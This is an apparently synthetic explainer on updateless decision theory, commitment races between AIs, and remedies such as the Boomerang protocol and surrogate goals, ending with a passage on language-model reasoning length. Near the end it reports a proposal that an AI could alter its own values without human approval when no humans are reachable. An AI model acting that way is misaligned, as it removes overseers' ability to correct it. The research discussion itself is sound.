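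*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains that such a program should pay when the predictor asks, but if someone offers it a plain bet on the digit, it should compute the digit and bet on the right answer. So the program has to use the digit's value when it bets, but not when it decides whether to pay the predictor.

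An uncomfortable consequence is that the program has to keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If its builder had been unsure whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, then by the same argument, the program would have to hand over $100 in a game whose prize depends on the sum being 5.

### Knowingly taking a loss

Many philosophers think that an agent that pays after computing the digit is making a plain mistake, since it gives up $100 knowing that it will get nothing back. William MacAskill devised a case to make this objection vivid. In one version, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers the room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion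 cases, and the agent can see the bomb.

An agent with a policy of taking the left-hand box even then will almost certainly find it empty and have nothing to clean. Judged in advance, the policy saves hours of cleaning in exchange for a tiny chance of death, and many people accept similar trades whenever they drive somewhere for convenience. But this agent can see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, it should still take the left-hand box, which MacAskill regards as a decisive objection to the theory.

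Causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept that, before computing the digit, an agent should bind itself to a policy of paying if it can, because at that point binding is an ordinary act with an expected gain of $450. It is a separate claim that an agent that never bound itself should pay anyway because it would have been wise to bind itself. Bomb cases are evidence against this second claim but not against the first.

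Defenders of the second claim sometimes argue that an agent that refuses to pay is inconsistent, because it disagrees with its earlier self. But an agent that predicts its own refusal and never plans to pay keeps to every plan it makes. It also averages $0 per game, while agents that pay average $450, and it would buy the binding device if it saw one in time. People still dispute whether that makes it irrational or only unlucky in the predictors it meets. An agent's designer needs only the first claim, since they can choose the policy before anyone computes the digit.

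### Seeing the prediction

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as *Agent Simulates Predictor*, in which the agent can work out what is in the opaque box by thinking instead of looking. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power the agent has, rather than running a copy of the agent. The agent, however, has enough computing power to run a copy of the predictor and find out what it predicted.

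| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Once the agent has worked out the prediction, only one column of the table still applies, and in either column taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because it knows that the agent will compute the prediction and then take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the prediction, and took only the opaque box because doing so is evidence that the box is full, would get $1 million.

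The agent's choice also depends on whether it believes that the prediction must match that choice. In models where both parties search for mathematical proofs, the agent can take one box and get the million if it can prove from its own axioms that the predictor's are sound, but lacks the time to run the predictor's search. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has time to run the search, the agent learns the prediction without knowing that it must be correct, and takes both boxes.

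The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before it knows the prediction. A reply in the discussion *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes how it might reason then. If the agent later finds a proof that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, it can take one box and so make the proof wrong. This policy makes the predictor less likely to find such a proof. But an agent that has already seen the proof can't reason this way, because by then it takes the prediction as given.

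### Choosing a program and a moment

*Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, turns these cases into a general rule. In its second version, the agent chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E_{\text{prior}}\big[\,U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and the expectation uses the agent's earliest beliefs. The first version chose one action at a time, and an agent could then fail to coordinate with itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the example of an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one, and can end up with $5. Choosing both presses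 as one policy gets it the $10.

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses whole policies in this way never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it already does whatever it would have bound itself to do. The proof assumes that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. That assumption is reasonable in many settings, but it excludes cases where the time an agent spends thinking affects its results.

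Dai had constructed two such cases, one where a prediction gives the agent a reason to decide quickly and one where it gives the agent a reason to take as long as possible. In the first, the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the copy chooses one box within that time. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps available, but if it uses them all, the opaque box will be empty. In the second, the agent picks one of a million boxes. The predictor has spent 10¹⁰⁰ steps guessing which one and has put $1 million in every other box. The agent has slightly more time than the predictor had, and it should use that time to make its choice hard to predict.

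The existing theory did not account for thinking time. Wei Dai (2011), in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, proposed a version that does, starting from a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Player A has to choose within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and player B has vastly longer. While working through the consequences of its options, B will probably compute A's choice, then treat that choice as fixed and defect.

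Dai's remedy is for A to turn itself into a different program, K, which simulates the original two players and cooperates only if both turned into K within a time limit. When B works out what A has done, it finds that A will cooperate only if B becomes K too, so B becomes K. B's extra thinking no longer does any harm, because A now cooperates only if B does.

In UDT2, then, an agent's options are the programs it could become, and it also considers when to become one. Dai suggested the following procedure. One part of the agent keeps working on mathematical questions and refining its probabilities. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts this part and asks it how good things would be if the agent became program $T$ at the present time $t$, for every $T$ it could become:

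$$T^* = \arg\max_{T} E_t\big[\,U \mid \text{the agent becomes } T \text{ at time } t\,\big].$$

The agent then becomes the program with the highest value. One program on the list is "go on thinking until the next interruption and ask again", so the agent keeps thinking for as long as that looks better than any other program.

In Drescher's problem, if the agent hasn't worked out the prediction at the first interruption and believes the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoffs are the same as for the free look inside the box. Becoming a program that takes only the opaque box is worth $900,000, and continuing to think is worth $101,000, so the agent stops thinking and becomes the one-box program. But if the first interruption comes after the agent has found that the opaque box is empty, taking only that box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000.

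UDT2 therefore needs the agent's beliefs to be good at the first interruption. They can be wrong about some things, but the agent must recognize how unreliable they are, so that it will usually choose to keep thinking. Otherwise, a single bad estimate can permanently turn it into a foolish program. Dai never made the procedure precise, and later said he was not very happy with it.

### Policy selection

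Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a more exact procedure with a fixed moment of choice, which uses a logical inductor to supply the probabilities. An agent that has $n$ steps in total goes through four stages:

1. It runs the inductor for a short time, $f(n)$, which is much less than $n$. That might be twenty steps out of a million.
2. Using the probabilities it has by then, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and gives an action as output.
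3. It runs the inductor for the rest of the time.
4. It feeds the later probabilities into the policy and takes the action that comes out.

The agent thinks for as long as it otherwise would, but it decides early what its later conclusions may affect. It can pick the policy "take whatever action ranks first at the end", which is what an ordinary reasoner does, and in most situations this policy will look best. In the game with the digit of pi, it picks a policy of paying, as long as the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage.

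It also does well in Drescher's problem, if the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent picks. If the predictor fills the opaque box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take both boxes at random just under 5% of the time, which is worth almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the best policy is always to take one box, because each percentage point of confidence is worth $10,000 and taking both boxes adds only $1,000.

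All this depends on how long the first stage lasts. Suppose the inductor concludes that 2 + 2 = 4 by step 10, assigns a sensible 50% probability to the digit being even by step 100, and computes the digit by step 1,000. It plays the usual game about the digit, and a second game in which the predictor asks for $100 because 2 + 2 is 4, but would have given it $1,000 if 2 + 2 were 5.

| Length of first stage | Game about 2 + 2 | Game about the digit |
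|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | May pay | May pay or refuse |
| 200 steps | Refuses | Pays |
| 5,000 steps | Refuses | Refuses |

With a first stage of 5 steps, the inductor's probabilities can be almost anything, and the agent is bound by a policy based on them. With 5,000 steps, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, like any other agent. The middle row looks right only if we have already decided that the agent should pay for hard digits and not for easy sums. An agent with a first stage of 200 steps would refuse to pay in a game about the tenth digit of pi if it could compute that digit in 50. Yet the tenth digit and the 87,653rd are equally fixed, and nothing in the theory explains why the agent should treat them differently.

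The first stage can be too long almost as soon as it starts. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wanted flowers and ran it only after checking that it would plant them. Planting takes effort, but the agent would rather exist and plant flowers than never exist. If it picks its policy before working out that it exists, it will choose to plant flowers. But an agent with sense data, or with axioms about itself, may work that out immediately. Once it does, it will see no reason to make the effort, and a creator who foresees this won't run it.

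Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and says it gives no guidance on how to choose $f$. One reader suggested adding an earlier stage to decide how to use the first one. Another answered that this gives more protection against learning too much, but means the agent makes the most important decision when it knows least. This is the regress of deciding how to decide, with a new difficulty. A chess program that spends too long choosing a search method wastes some of its time, but an agent that spends too long choosing a policy may also have lost the chance to choose the one it wanted.

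The method fails on some problems no matter how long its first stage is. In Demski's example, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment, but not if the agent crosses for a good reason. Demski sketches an argument that the agent will eventually find a proof that crossing is a bad idea, and will then stop crossing except as an experiment. A shorter first stage only delays this. At least one reader doubted that the proof works.

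### How much of its thinking should the agent use?

The table suggests that an agent should let some of its conclusions affect its choice of policy and exclude others. *Understanding Trust* gives an example that shows one possible way to separate the two, at least for ordinary evidence. The predictor tosses a coin of unknown bias, and the agent thinks every degree of bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the predictor shows the agent some practice tosses. Using the same sums as above, the predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands heads and may give $1,000 if it lands tails.

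Suppose that after tails, the predictor considers what the agent would have done after seeing the *same* practice tosses. The agent should then learn from those tosses, and pay if asked when its credence in heads is below the limit of 91%. After five heads in a row, its credence is 6/7, or about 86%, so it should pay. After twenty, its credence is 21/22, or about 95%, so it should refuse.

Suppose that after tails, the predictor considers every possible set of practice tosses and gives the $1,000 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. A policy of paying after one particular set then raises the agent's chance of a reward whichever set it actually sees. If the agent's credence in heads after that set is $p$, the policy is worth $500 − 100p$ dollars, weighted by the probability of the set. Since $p$ is at most 1, the amount before weighting is at least $400. So the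 agent should pay even after seeing twenty heads in a row, as it would if it had seen no tosses.

In both versions, the agent uses the information to exactly the same extent as the predictor does when it imagines the agent in the other case. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own thinking in the same way, and to act on its latest conclusions unless it has a good reason not to. That would do a lot to make up for its early beliefs, which they call "terrible" because a logical inductor that has barely started can believe almost anything.

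Demski and colleagues don't have a theorem for this. One obstacle is that what an agent "observes" by thinking is its whole state of belief, which is harder to plan for than a coin flip, where it can list the possible results and choose a response to each. At any time, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements. The agent therefore has no probability for the belief state its policy is supposed to respond to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would make the rest work.

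### Which earlier self should decide?

A fixed first stage makes one early version of the AI responsible for every decision. A researcher who writes as Diffractor developed UDT1.01, a procedure in which the AI instead consults different past versions of itself about different effects of an action.

| What the action affects | Example | Whose beliefs to use |
|---|---|---|
| The future | A chess move changes the position | The present self's |
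| An earlier event that depended on a prediction of the action | The predictor fills the opaque box | Those of the past self for whom that event still depended on the choice |
| A case that didn't come about | The $1,000 for an odd digit | Those of the latest self that didn't know which case it was in |

The principle behind the table is to defer to the most recent self that could still have bound the agent's later choices and hadn't yet seen how things turned out. An earlier self would have preferred to wait, because it could make the binding choice later with more knowledge. A more recent self would object that the matter was already settled. The agent can't consult its future self, and there is no fact about what it would believe if pi had different digits, so only one candidate remains. Under Diffractor's rule, that candidate is as well informed as it can be, which is an advantage over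 using a fixed first stage.

There is also a correction for cases where the past self expected the present self to misjudge the situation, as Ulysses expects to do once he hears the Sirens.

A strong enough present reason can outweigh these past interests. In the game with the digit, the latest self that didn't know the answer gave both cases equal weight, so paying remains worthwhile as long as handing over the money does less than $1,000 worth of harm. An agent that unexpectedly needs its last $100 for an ambulance, for example, can keep it.

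Diffractor calls the procedure's assumptions concerningly strong and couldn't get the procedure to work with a logical inductor. The problem again comes from the agent's own thinking. An agent can plan in advance how to respond to each thing it might see. But to choose a good plan, it has to calculate how well each plan would do, and it has no plan for responding to the results of those calculations. If it makes one, choosing that plan takes further calculations.

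### The trade-off between learning and strategic advantage

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no better procedure can remove the tradeoff between using information and ignoring it. An agent that learns a digit of pi and lets its actions depend on it can win ordinary bets and do better mathematics, but it loses the benefit of coordinating with the self it would have been if the digit had been different. The same tradeoff applies to every piece of information. An agent can't escape it by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because it has already lost the benefit of coordination if that decision depends on what it learned, and it is simply being updateless if the decision doesn't.

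Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn whatever it likes, then respond as its past self would have wanted in that situation. The program that computes the digit for a plain bet and still pays the predictor does this. Yudkowsky thinks information harms only agents that can't help acting on it in the ordinary way.

Soto agreed, and explained that talk of agents being "scared" to learn was a caricature. An updateless agent has to decide from its early beliefs which later actions should depend on which later conclusions. Suppose letting an action depend on some conclusion would gain 10 points in one kind of situation and lose 10 in another. An agent that thinks the first kind is 70% likely will allow the dependence, and one that thinks it is 30% likely won't. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. More thinking would improve their estimates,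 but it might also reveal the conclusion before they have decided whether the action should depend on it.

Yudkowsky's reply is right about an agent that can foresee the situations it will face. If it knows that the digit will matter only in a quiz and in the predictor's game, it can plan to use the digit in the quiz and disregard it in the game, and it loses nothing by doing so. Soto's point applies to everything the agent can't foresee, which is nearly everything early in its thinking. An agent that stops revising its policy that early may be stuck with a bad one. When several agents each try to settle their policies first, they can end up racing to decide with as little thought as possible.

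### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One commenter on Soto's post suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but updates normally on what it calculates. Such an agent would pay in the original coin game. It wouldn't have to care about worlds where 2 + 2 is 5, and its poor early beliefs about mathematics would stop mattering once it had thought for a while. The commenter accepted that the agent would do badly in the game with the digit of pi, but doubted that such games are common.

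The compromise also fails in Drescher's problem, where the agent calculates the prediction. The agent will then take both boxes and get $1,000. Soto adds that situations structured like the digit game are likely to arise whenever agents bargain with others that can predict them.

The compromise can also give the agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which the commenter had hoped would never happen. If the predictor asks for $100 and the agent hasn't computed the digit, the agent pays, because the request is an observation and the agent doesn't update on observations. If it checks the digit before answering, it updates on the result and refuses. Before the game, the agent can see that a habit of checking would lower its expected winnings by $450, so it has a reason not to check.

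The boundary is also hard to draw, as Soto pointed out. An agent that reads the digit from a calculator has observed it, so on a literal reading it should pay, but it should refuse if it worked out the same digit itself. One could count the calculator as part of the agent, but then a reference book or a helpful mathematician might count too.

The commenter's other suggestion is more promising. An agent that updates on its calculations can still bind itself in a particular game if it sees the game coming. For example, it might hand $100 to a third party, with instructions to pass it on if the predictor asks. The agent doesn't need a theory of which past self to obey, and it can rely on rough beliefs about this one game. The predictor might be a fraud who asks everyone for $100 and never pays out, but the agent still gains on average by binding itself unless the chance of fraud is above about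 82%, and it can lose at most $100. An agent that bound itself always to follow its earliest beliefs would have no such limit on its losses.

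## What happens when several agents each want to commit first?

The predictor in the game about pi follows a fixed rule, so an agent that binds itself to pay knows what it will get in return. What it will get from a rival is harder to predict when the rival is also deciding whether to bind itself.

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Keeping going can represent any aggressive demand, and swerving any concession. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first:

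| | Rival yields | Rival is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent is aggressive | 4, 1 | −2, −2 |

If the rival yields with probability $p$, then

$$EU(\text{aggressive}) = 4p - 2(1-p) = 6p - 2, \qquad EU(\text{yield}) = 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p.$$

Aggression is better when $p$, the probability that the other agent yields, is above 0.75. If each agent puts $p$ at 0.8, aggression is worth 2.8 and yielding 2.6, so both bind themselves to aggression. Each gets −2, although both could have had 3 by yielding. Their arithmetic is correct, but neither agent accounted for the other doing the same calculation when it estimated $p$.

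With more thought, either agent might have worked out what the other was about to do and yielded, getting 1 instead of −2. But a rival can exploit an agent known to think this way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent yields to any commitment it learns about, since 1 is better than −2, so a rival that knows this can commit to aggression and get 4. The agent may therefore fear that thinking about its rival will lead it to yield. It can prevent this by committing while it still knows little, in the hope that the rival will learn of its commitment and yield instead. When both agents reason like this, they are in a *commitment race*.

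Fear of exploitation makes rash commitments more attractive. An agent that expects its rival to take advantage of any hesitation expects a payoff of only 1 if it waits. If it commits, it gets 4 if the rival gives way and −2 if the rival has already committed. Committing is then better when the chance that the rival will give way is above 50%, rather than the 75% required without that fear.

The agent that commits "first" is the one whose choice the other takes as given, even if it decides later. For example, an agent that decides on Monday can be second to one that decides on Tuesday if it predicts the Tuesday decision and adjusts to it.

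Commitments meant only to prevent bullying can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, then meet years later and find that they define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 60 units of fuel, of which A could use all 60 and B at most 30. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 30 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same proportion of the most it could use, so A gets 40 and B gets 20. If A has bound itself to insist on 40 and B on 30, they demand 70 units in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

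### When two updateless agents meet

An agent that becomes updateless is effectively making a great many commitments at once. This gives it an advantage in Chicken against an ordinary agent that can predict it, because the ordinary agent sees that it has settled on aggression and yields.

Abram Demski argued in 2019 that the advantage disappears when two updateless agents meet. Each wants to settle its policy before it learns the other's, so that the other has to react. Each would also like to know how the other will react, but wants to decide how to use that knowledge before acquiring it. Demski thinks this leads to a race to make the least informed decision. A policy has to cover everything the rival might do, so choosing one takes more thought than choosing a single action, and the race leaves the agents less time to think.

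Agents that try to commit first also give up the usual means of coordinating. Drivers know which side of the road to use because they have seen what other drivers do. An agent that fixes its policy before learning anything about its rivals can't use experience this way.

Two separate agents don't share the early beliefs that let an updateless agent coordinate with its own later selves. Soto thinks that agents with different priors may therefore fail to coordinate. If one agent initially gives its rival a 0.9 chance of yielding and the other gives 0.8, both commit to aggression. If the second agent's estimate is 0.6 instead, it yields and the first commits, but only by luck. Neither agent can check the other's beliefs without risking the discovery it is trying to avoid.

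It isn't clear that experience would remove such differences. Committing to aggression is a large bet on one's early beliefs, and agents that make many such bets may not last long. But agents that always adapt to their rivals may lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto leaves open which kind would do better, and thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents end up equally updateless.

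### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races are a problem only for agents that respond foolishly to a rival's commitment. A sensible agent, on this view, refuses to yield just often enough that aggression gains the rival nothing. If the fair result in Chicken is 3 each, the agent should yield to a committed aggressor slightly less than five times in six. The aggressor then averages just under 3, which is no better than it would do by yielding. The agent averages about 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by always yielding, but a rival that knows this policy has no reason to be aggressive. The agent responds the same way no matter when the rival committed, so the rival gains nothing by committing first.

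DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this works only if the rival chooses its policy in response to the agent's. The rival may have committed earlier, when it expected most agents to give way. The sensible agent itself refuses to let the rival's demands shape its policy, so it can't be confident that the rival will be more accommodating. A fight leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but each may have thought the risk worthwhile given what it knew when it committed.

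The agents also need similar ideas of fairness. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and each thinks a fair split gives it $6 and the other $4. If one demands $6, the other accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time, which keeps the first agent's average just below $4. About a third of their deals fail, even though both follow the rule. This is still much better than certain conflict, and a good reason to think capable agents would lose less in these races than Kokotajlo's bullies.

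Capable agents might also reason alike and know it. An agent that is sure its rival will make the same choice should yield, because it will get 3 instead of −2. Yielding can also be better when the agent is unsure. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival mirrors its choice, and suppose that otherwise the rival will yield. Aggression is then worth $4 - 6r$ and yielding is worth 3, so the agent should yield if $r$ is above 1/6. This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about its rival's, so a causal decision theorist would reject it.

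It is also less useful outside symmetrical games. In the dispute over fuel, "making the same choice" could mean that both agents ask for half or that both ask for the same proportion of what they could use. DiGiovanni adds that two agents can share a decision theory and still model the problem differently or notice different evidence. There is also no best way of bargaining that every intelligent agent would discover, because what works depends on the other party. Agents that have met different rivals may have learned different methods, and they may face important negotiations long before they reach their full capability.

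DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. Kokotajlo has also become fairly optimistic, but still treats the problem as a priority. People are bad at handling threats, yet societies mostly function, and AIs may learn defences that remove the incentive to bully. An AI might also study bargaining in general but put off thinking about what particular rivals have committed to.

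*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) proposed a stronger version of this last idea, in which a superintelligent AI could resist pressure from a rival simply by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Not simulating a rival keeps an agent from discovering reasons to give way, but also from discovering that their demands are incompatible.

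### How much depends on reading the other agent?

A commitment influences a rival only if the rival learns of it or predicts it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window gains nothing if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. If neither agent can read or predict the other, they may still choose to act aggressively, but they have no reason to commit before they have finished thinking.

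This suggests deliberately putting on the blindfold as a defence. If both drivers are known to be wearing one, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel. But a blindfolded driver can't avoid a rival who has already thrown out their wheel. And if two agents never communicate and only reason about each other, wearing a blindfold means not thinking about the other agent at all.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a related danger in 1984. Two people live on an island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, even if doing so would kill them both, and so forces the other to work as a slave. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threats pointless. One day the bomb's owner forgets this change and threatens to set it off unless the other hands over a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Committing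 to ignore threats was a good choice, but it protected the slave only while the bomb's owner remembered it.

If agents could read each other's commitments instantly and with perfect reliability, they would avoid collisions, because whoever committed later would see the earlier commitment and yield. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a more dangerous case, in which agents can verify each other's commitments but need time to do so. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and both may do this before either finds out about the other's demand.

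The payoffs from Chicken show how better reading can start a race. Suppose both agents rush to commit, each is equally likely to be first, and the later one sees the earlier commitment in time with probability $v$. If it does, the agents get 4 and 1, which averages 2.5. If it doesn't, both get −2. Rushing is therefore worth

$$2.5v - 2(1-v) = 4.5v - 2.$$

An agent that waits while its rival rushes gets a payoff of 1, so rushing is better when $v$ is above two-thirds. At $v = 0.6$, an agent that expects its rival to rush should wait. At $v = 0.8$, both should rush, and one encounter in five ends in a crash. Crashes become rare only when reading is almost perfect, and being first is then worth even more.

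Reading each other can also make it easier for agents to cooperate. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* is about agents transparent enough to rely on each other's promises. Each agent can commit to cooperate if the other does, as Dai's program K did. This solves problems where both sides want the same outcome and fear only betrayal. In Chicken, however, each side wants a different outcome, and the two may still make conditional commitments that demand different ones.

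Game theorists often call this difficulty *equilibrium selection*. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. Chicken has one in which A yields to B and another in which B yields to A. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, objects that the term names the problem without explaining why capable agents would fail to coordinate. The explanation has to come from what each agent believes about the other when it commits, which in the first example is each agent's 0.8.

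### Revising a commitment that overlooked something

An agent that commits early may be badly wrong because it never thought of some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the start. It should then follow the policy that would have looked best with those corrected beliefs.

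They use a version of Chicken in which a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. Alice has committed to being aggressive whatever happens. With the payoffs above, she expects the predictor to foresee this and yield, which gives her 4. Instead, the predictor is aggressive, and she considers for the first time that some predictors may be aggressive no matter what she does.

If Alice were *closed-minded*, she would stick to her policy and crash. An *open-minded* Alice works out the probability $c$ that she should have assigned, before the game, to facing such a stubborn predictor. Constant aggression is worth $4 - 6c$, since it gets 4 from an ordinary predictor and −2 from a stubborn one. Giving way to aggression is worth 1 against either, so she should give way if $c$ is above 50%. If $c$ is 30%, she stays aggressive and crashes, because she corrects her starting beliefs but still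 doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence. An agent that updated in the ordinary way would yield as soon as it saw the predictor's aggression.

The method could help an AI that had committed to one standard of fairness without knowing there were others. But it assumes that the AI has a sensible way to assign probabilities to ideas it has just thought of. Macé and colleagues leave aside logical uncertainty, so their method doesn't yet cover an agent whose early beliefs about mathematics were poor.

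Rivals can also exploit an agent's willingness to revise its policy. An ordinary predictor that foresees Alice will settle on $c = 0.6$ can be aggressive just to make her think of stubborn predictors. She then gives way, and the predictor gets 4 while she gets 1. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that refuses to revise its policy when revising would allow this exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version because, by Alice's corrected beliefs, constant aggression is worth only 0.4.

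Agents could end up in a new race to be the first to stop revising their policies. Rivals may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. Open-mindedness also corrects only oversights. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that have thought of every possibility still have a reason not to let their demands depend on each other's. As in the original game, each may then be aggressive because it expects the other to yield.

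### A delay before commitments bind

Another remedy is a protocol called Boomerang. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records their order. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent that made it can withdraw it before then.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice publishes a commitment to aggression, and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen it, does the same. Before their deadlines, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which nobody else can read until the deadline has passed. Only Bob, who published later, can make his decision depend on Alice's. His best choice is "withdraw if Alice keeps hers". If she keeps it, he yields and gets 1 instead of −2. If she withdraws, his commitment stands and he gets 4, the same as if he had decided to keep it regardless. Because the decisions are sealed, he also can't scare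 Alice into withdrawing by showing her that he never will.

The minute also gives Alice and Bob time to find a better deal. If they can transfer points, Bob might offer Alice 1.5 points if they both yield. She would get 4.5 instead of 4, and he would get 1.5 instead of 1. Another rule lets Alice make her withdrawal depend on Bob's promise, even though his promise becomes binding after she decides.

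Agents still have a reason to publish first, since Alice has the better position, but a hasty commitment now does much less harm. Getting everyone to use the protocol is difficult. It has to be the easiest way to make a credible commitment, and an AI that can rewrite its own code might bind itself before joining, in which case agents would race to commit before the protocol applies. Bob might also keep his commitment regardless, to build a reputation for ruthlessness that will help him in later games. An agent could bypass the seal by having a trusted go-between submit its decision and vouch for it. The protocol also can't help agents that predict each other without communicating.

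### Making a collision less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves the original dispute unresolved but changes what happens if it goes badly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine people who have representatives play a game for them, and ask whether those people can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is guaranteed to do at least as well as before, however the representatives would have played.

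One example in DiGiovanni's agenda is a simulated war. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. Another is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose an AI would make concessions to stop a rival from destroying its factories. It could build a successor that cares slightly more about stopping the rival from painting a certain rock blue, and would make the same concessions to prevent that. The rival can then gain just as much by threatening to paint the rock, and if it carries out the threat, the only result is a blue rock. Neither method requires the two sides to agree on what is fair.

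*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Under the paper's method, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other. In Chicken, two aggressive agents would each get at least 1 instead of −2.

But a softer collision can encourage aggression. If it now gives each agent exactly 1, aggression is worth

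$$4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p,$$

which is more than the $1 + 2p$ from yielding whenever the rival has any chance of yielding. Two agents that would both have yielded and received 3 each might now both be aggressive and get 1. The improvement is safe only if the agents don't change their demands because of it. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore considers a condition called *participation independence*, under which an agent demands the same amount whether or not its rival takes part. An agent that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of yielding would have yielded without the arrangement, so it must still yield with it.

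A rival has to be able to verify this, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise because it concerns what the agent *would* have done in a different situation. The remedy therefore depends heavily on agents understanding how the others make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. In some of their settings, even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard, so an agent short of time may not find one.

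An agent might also refuse a softer collision to signal that it is aggressive, hoping to persuade its rival to ask for less. This is one of three obstacles addressed in 2026 work listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Another obstacle is that the agents may prefer different improvements. If one proposes a simulation that favours its own army and the other proposes a coin toss, they have a new bargaining problem, and each has a reason to commit to its own proposal first. They would be competing over a smaller range of outcomes, but if neither gives way, they are left with the original collision.

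Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that sets its demands afterwards still has something to lose when a rival threatens the new goal, so it has a reason not to demand too much. DiGiovanni warns that developers could accidentally block this remedy with a seemingly prudent rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war had left nobody to give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

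## Does longer reasoning make language models' answers better or worse?

A language model's reasoning is easy to interrupt, so researchers can check whether its later conclusions are better than its earlier ones. They copy the reasoning up to some point, add an instruction to answer at once, and compare that answer with the one the model gives if it continues. They usually measure the length of the reasoning in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

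On hard problems, some reasoning is clearly better than none. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model solved 82% when it reasoned in full and 21% when it skipped the reasoning. The dispute is about the effect of further reasoning once the model has found an answer.

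### Correct answers that a model gives up

Wei and colleagues also examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's first line of reasoning seldom caused its errors, most of which appeared during later reflection, after it had already inferred the right answer.

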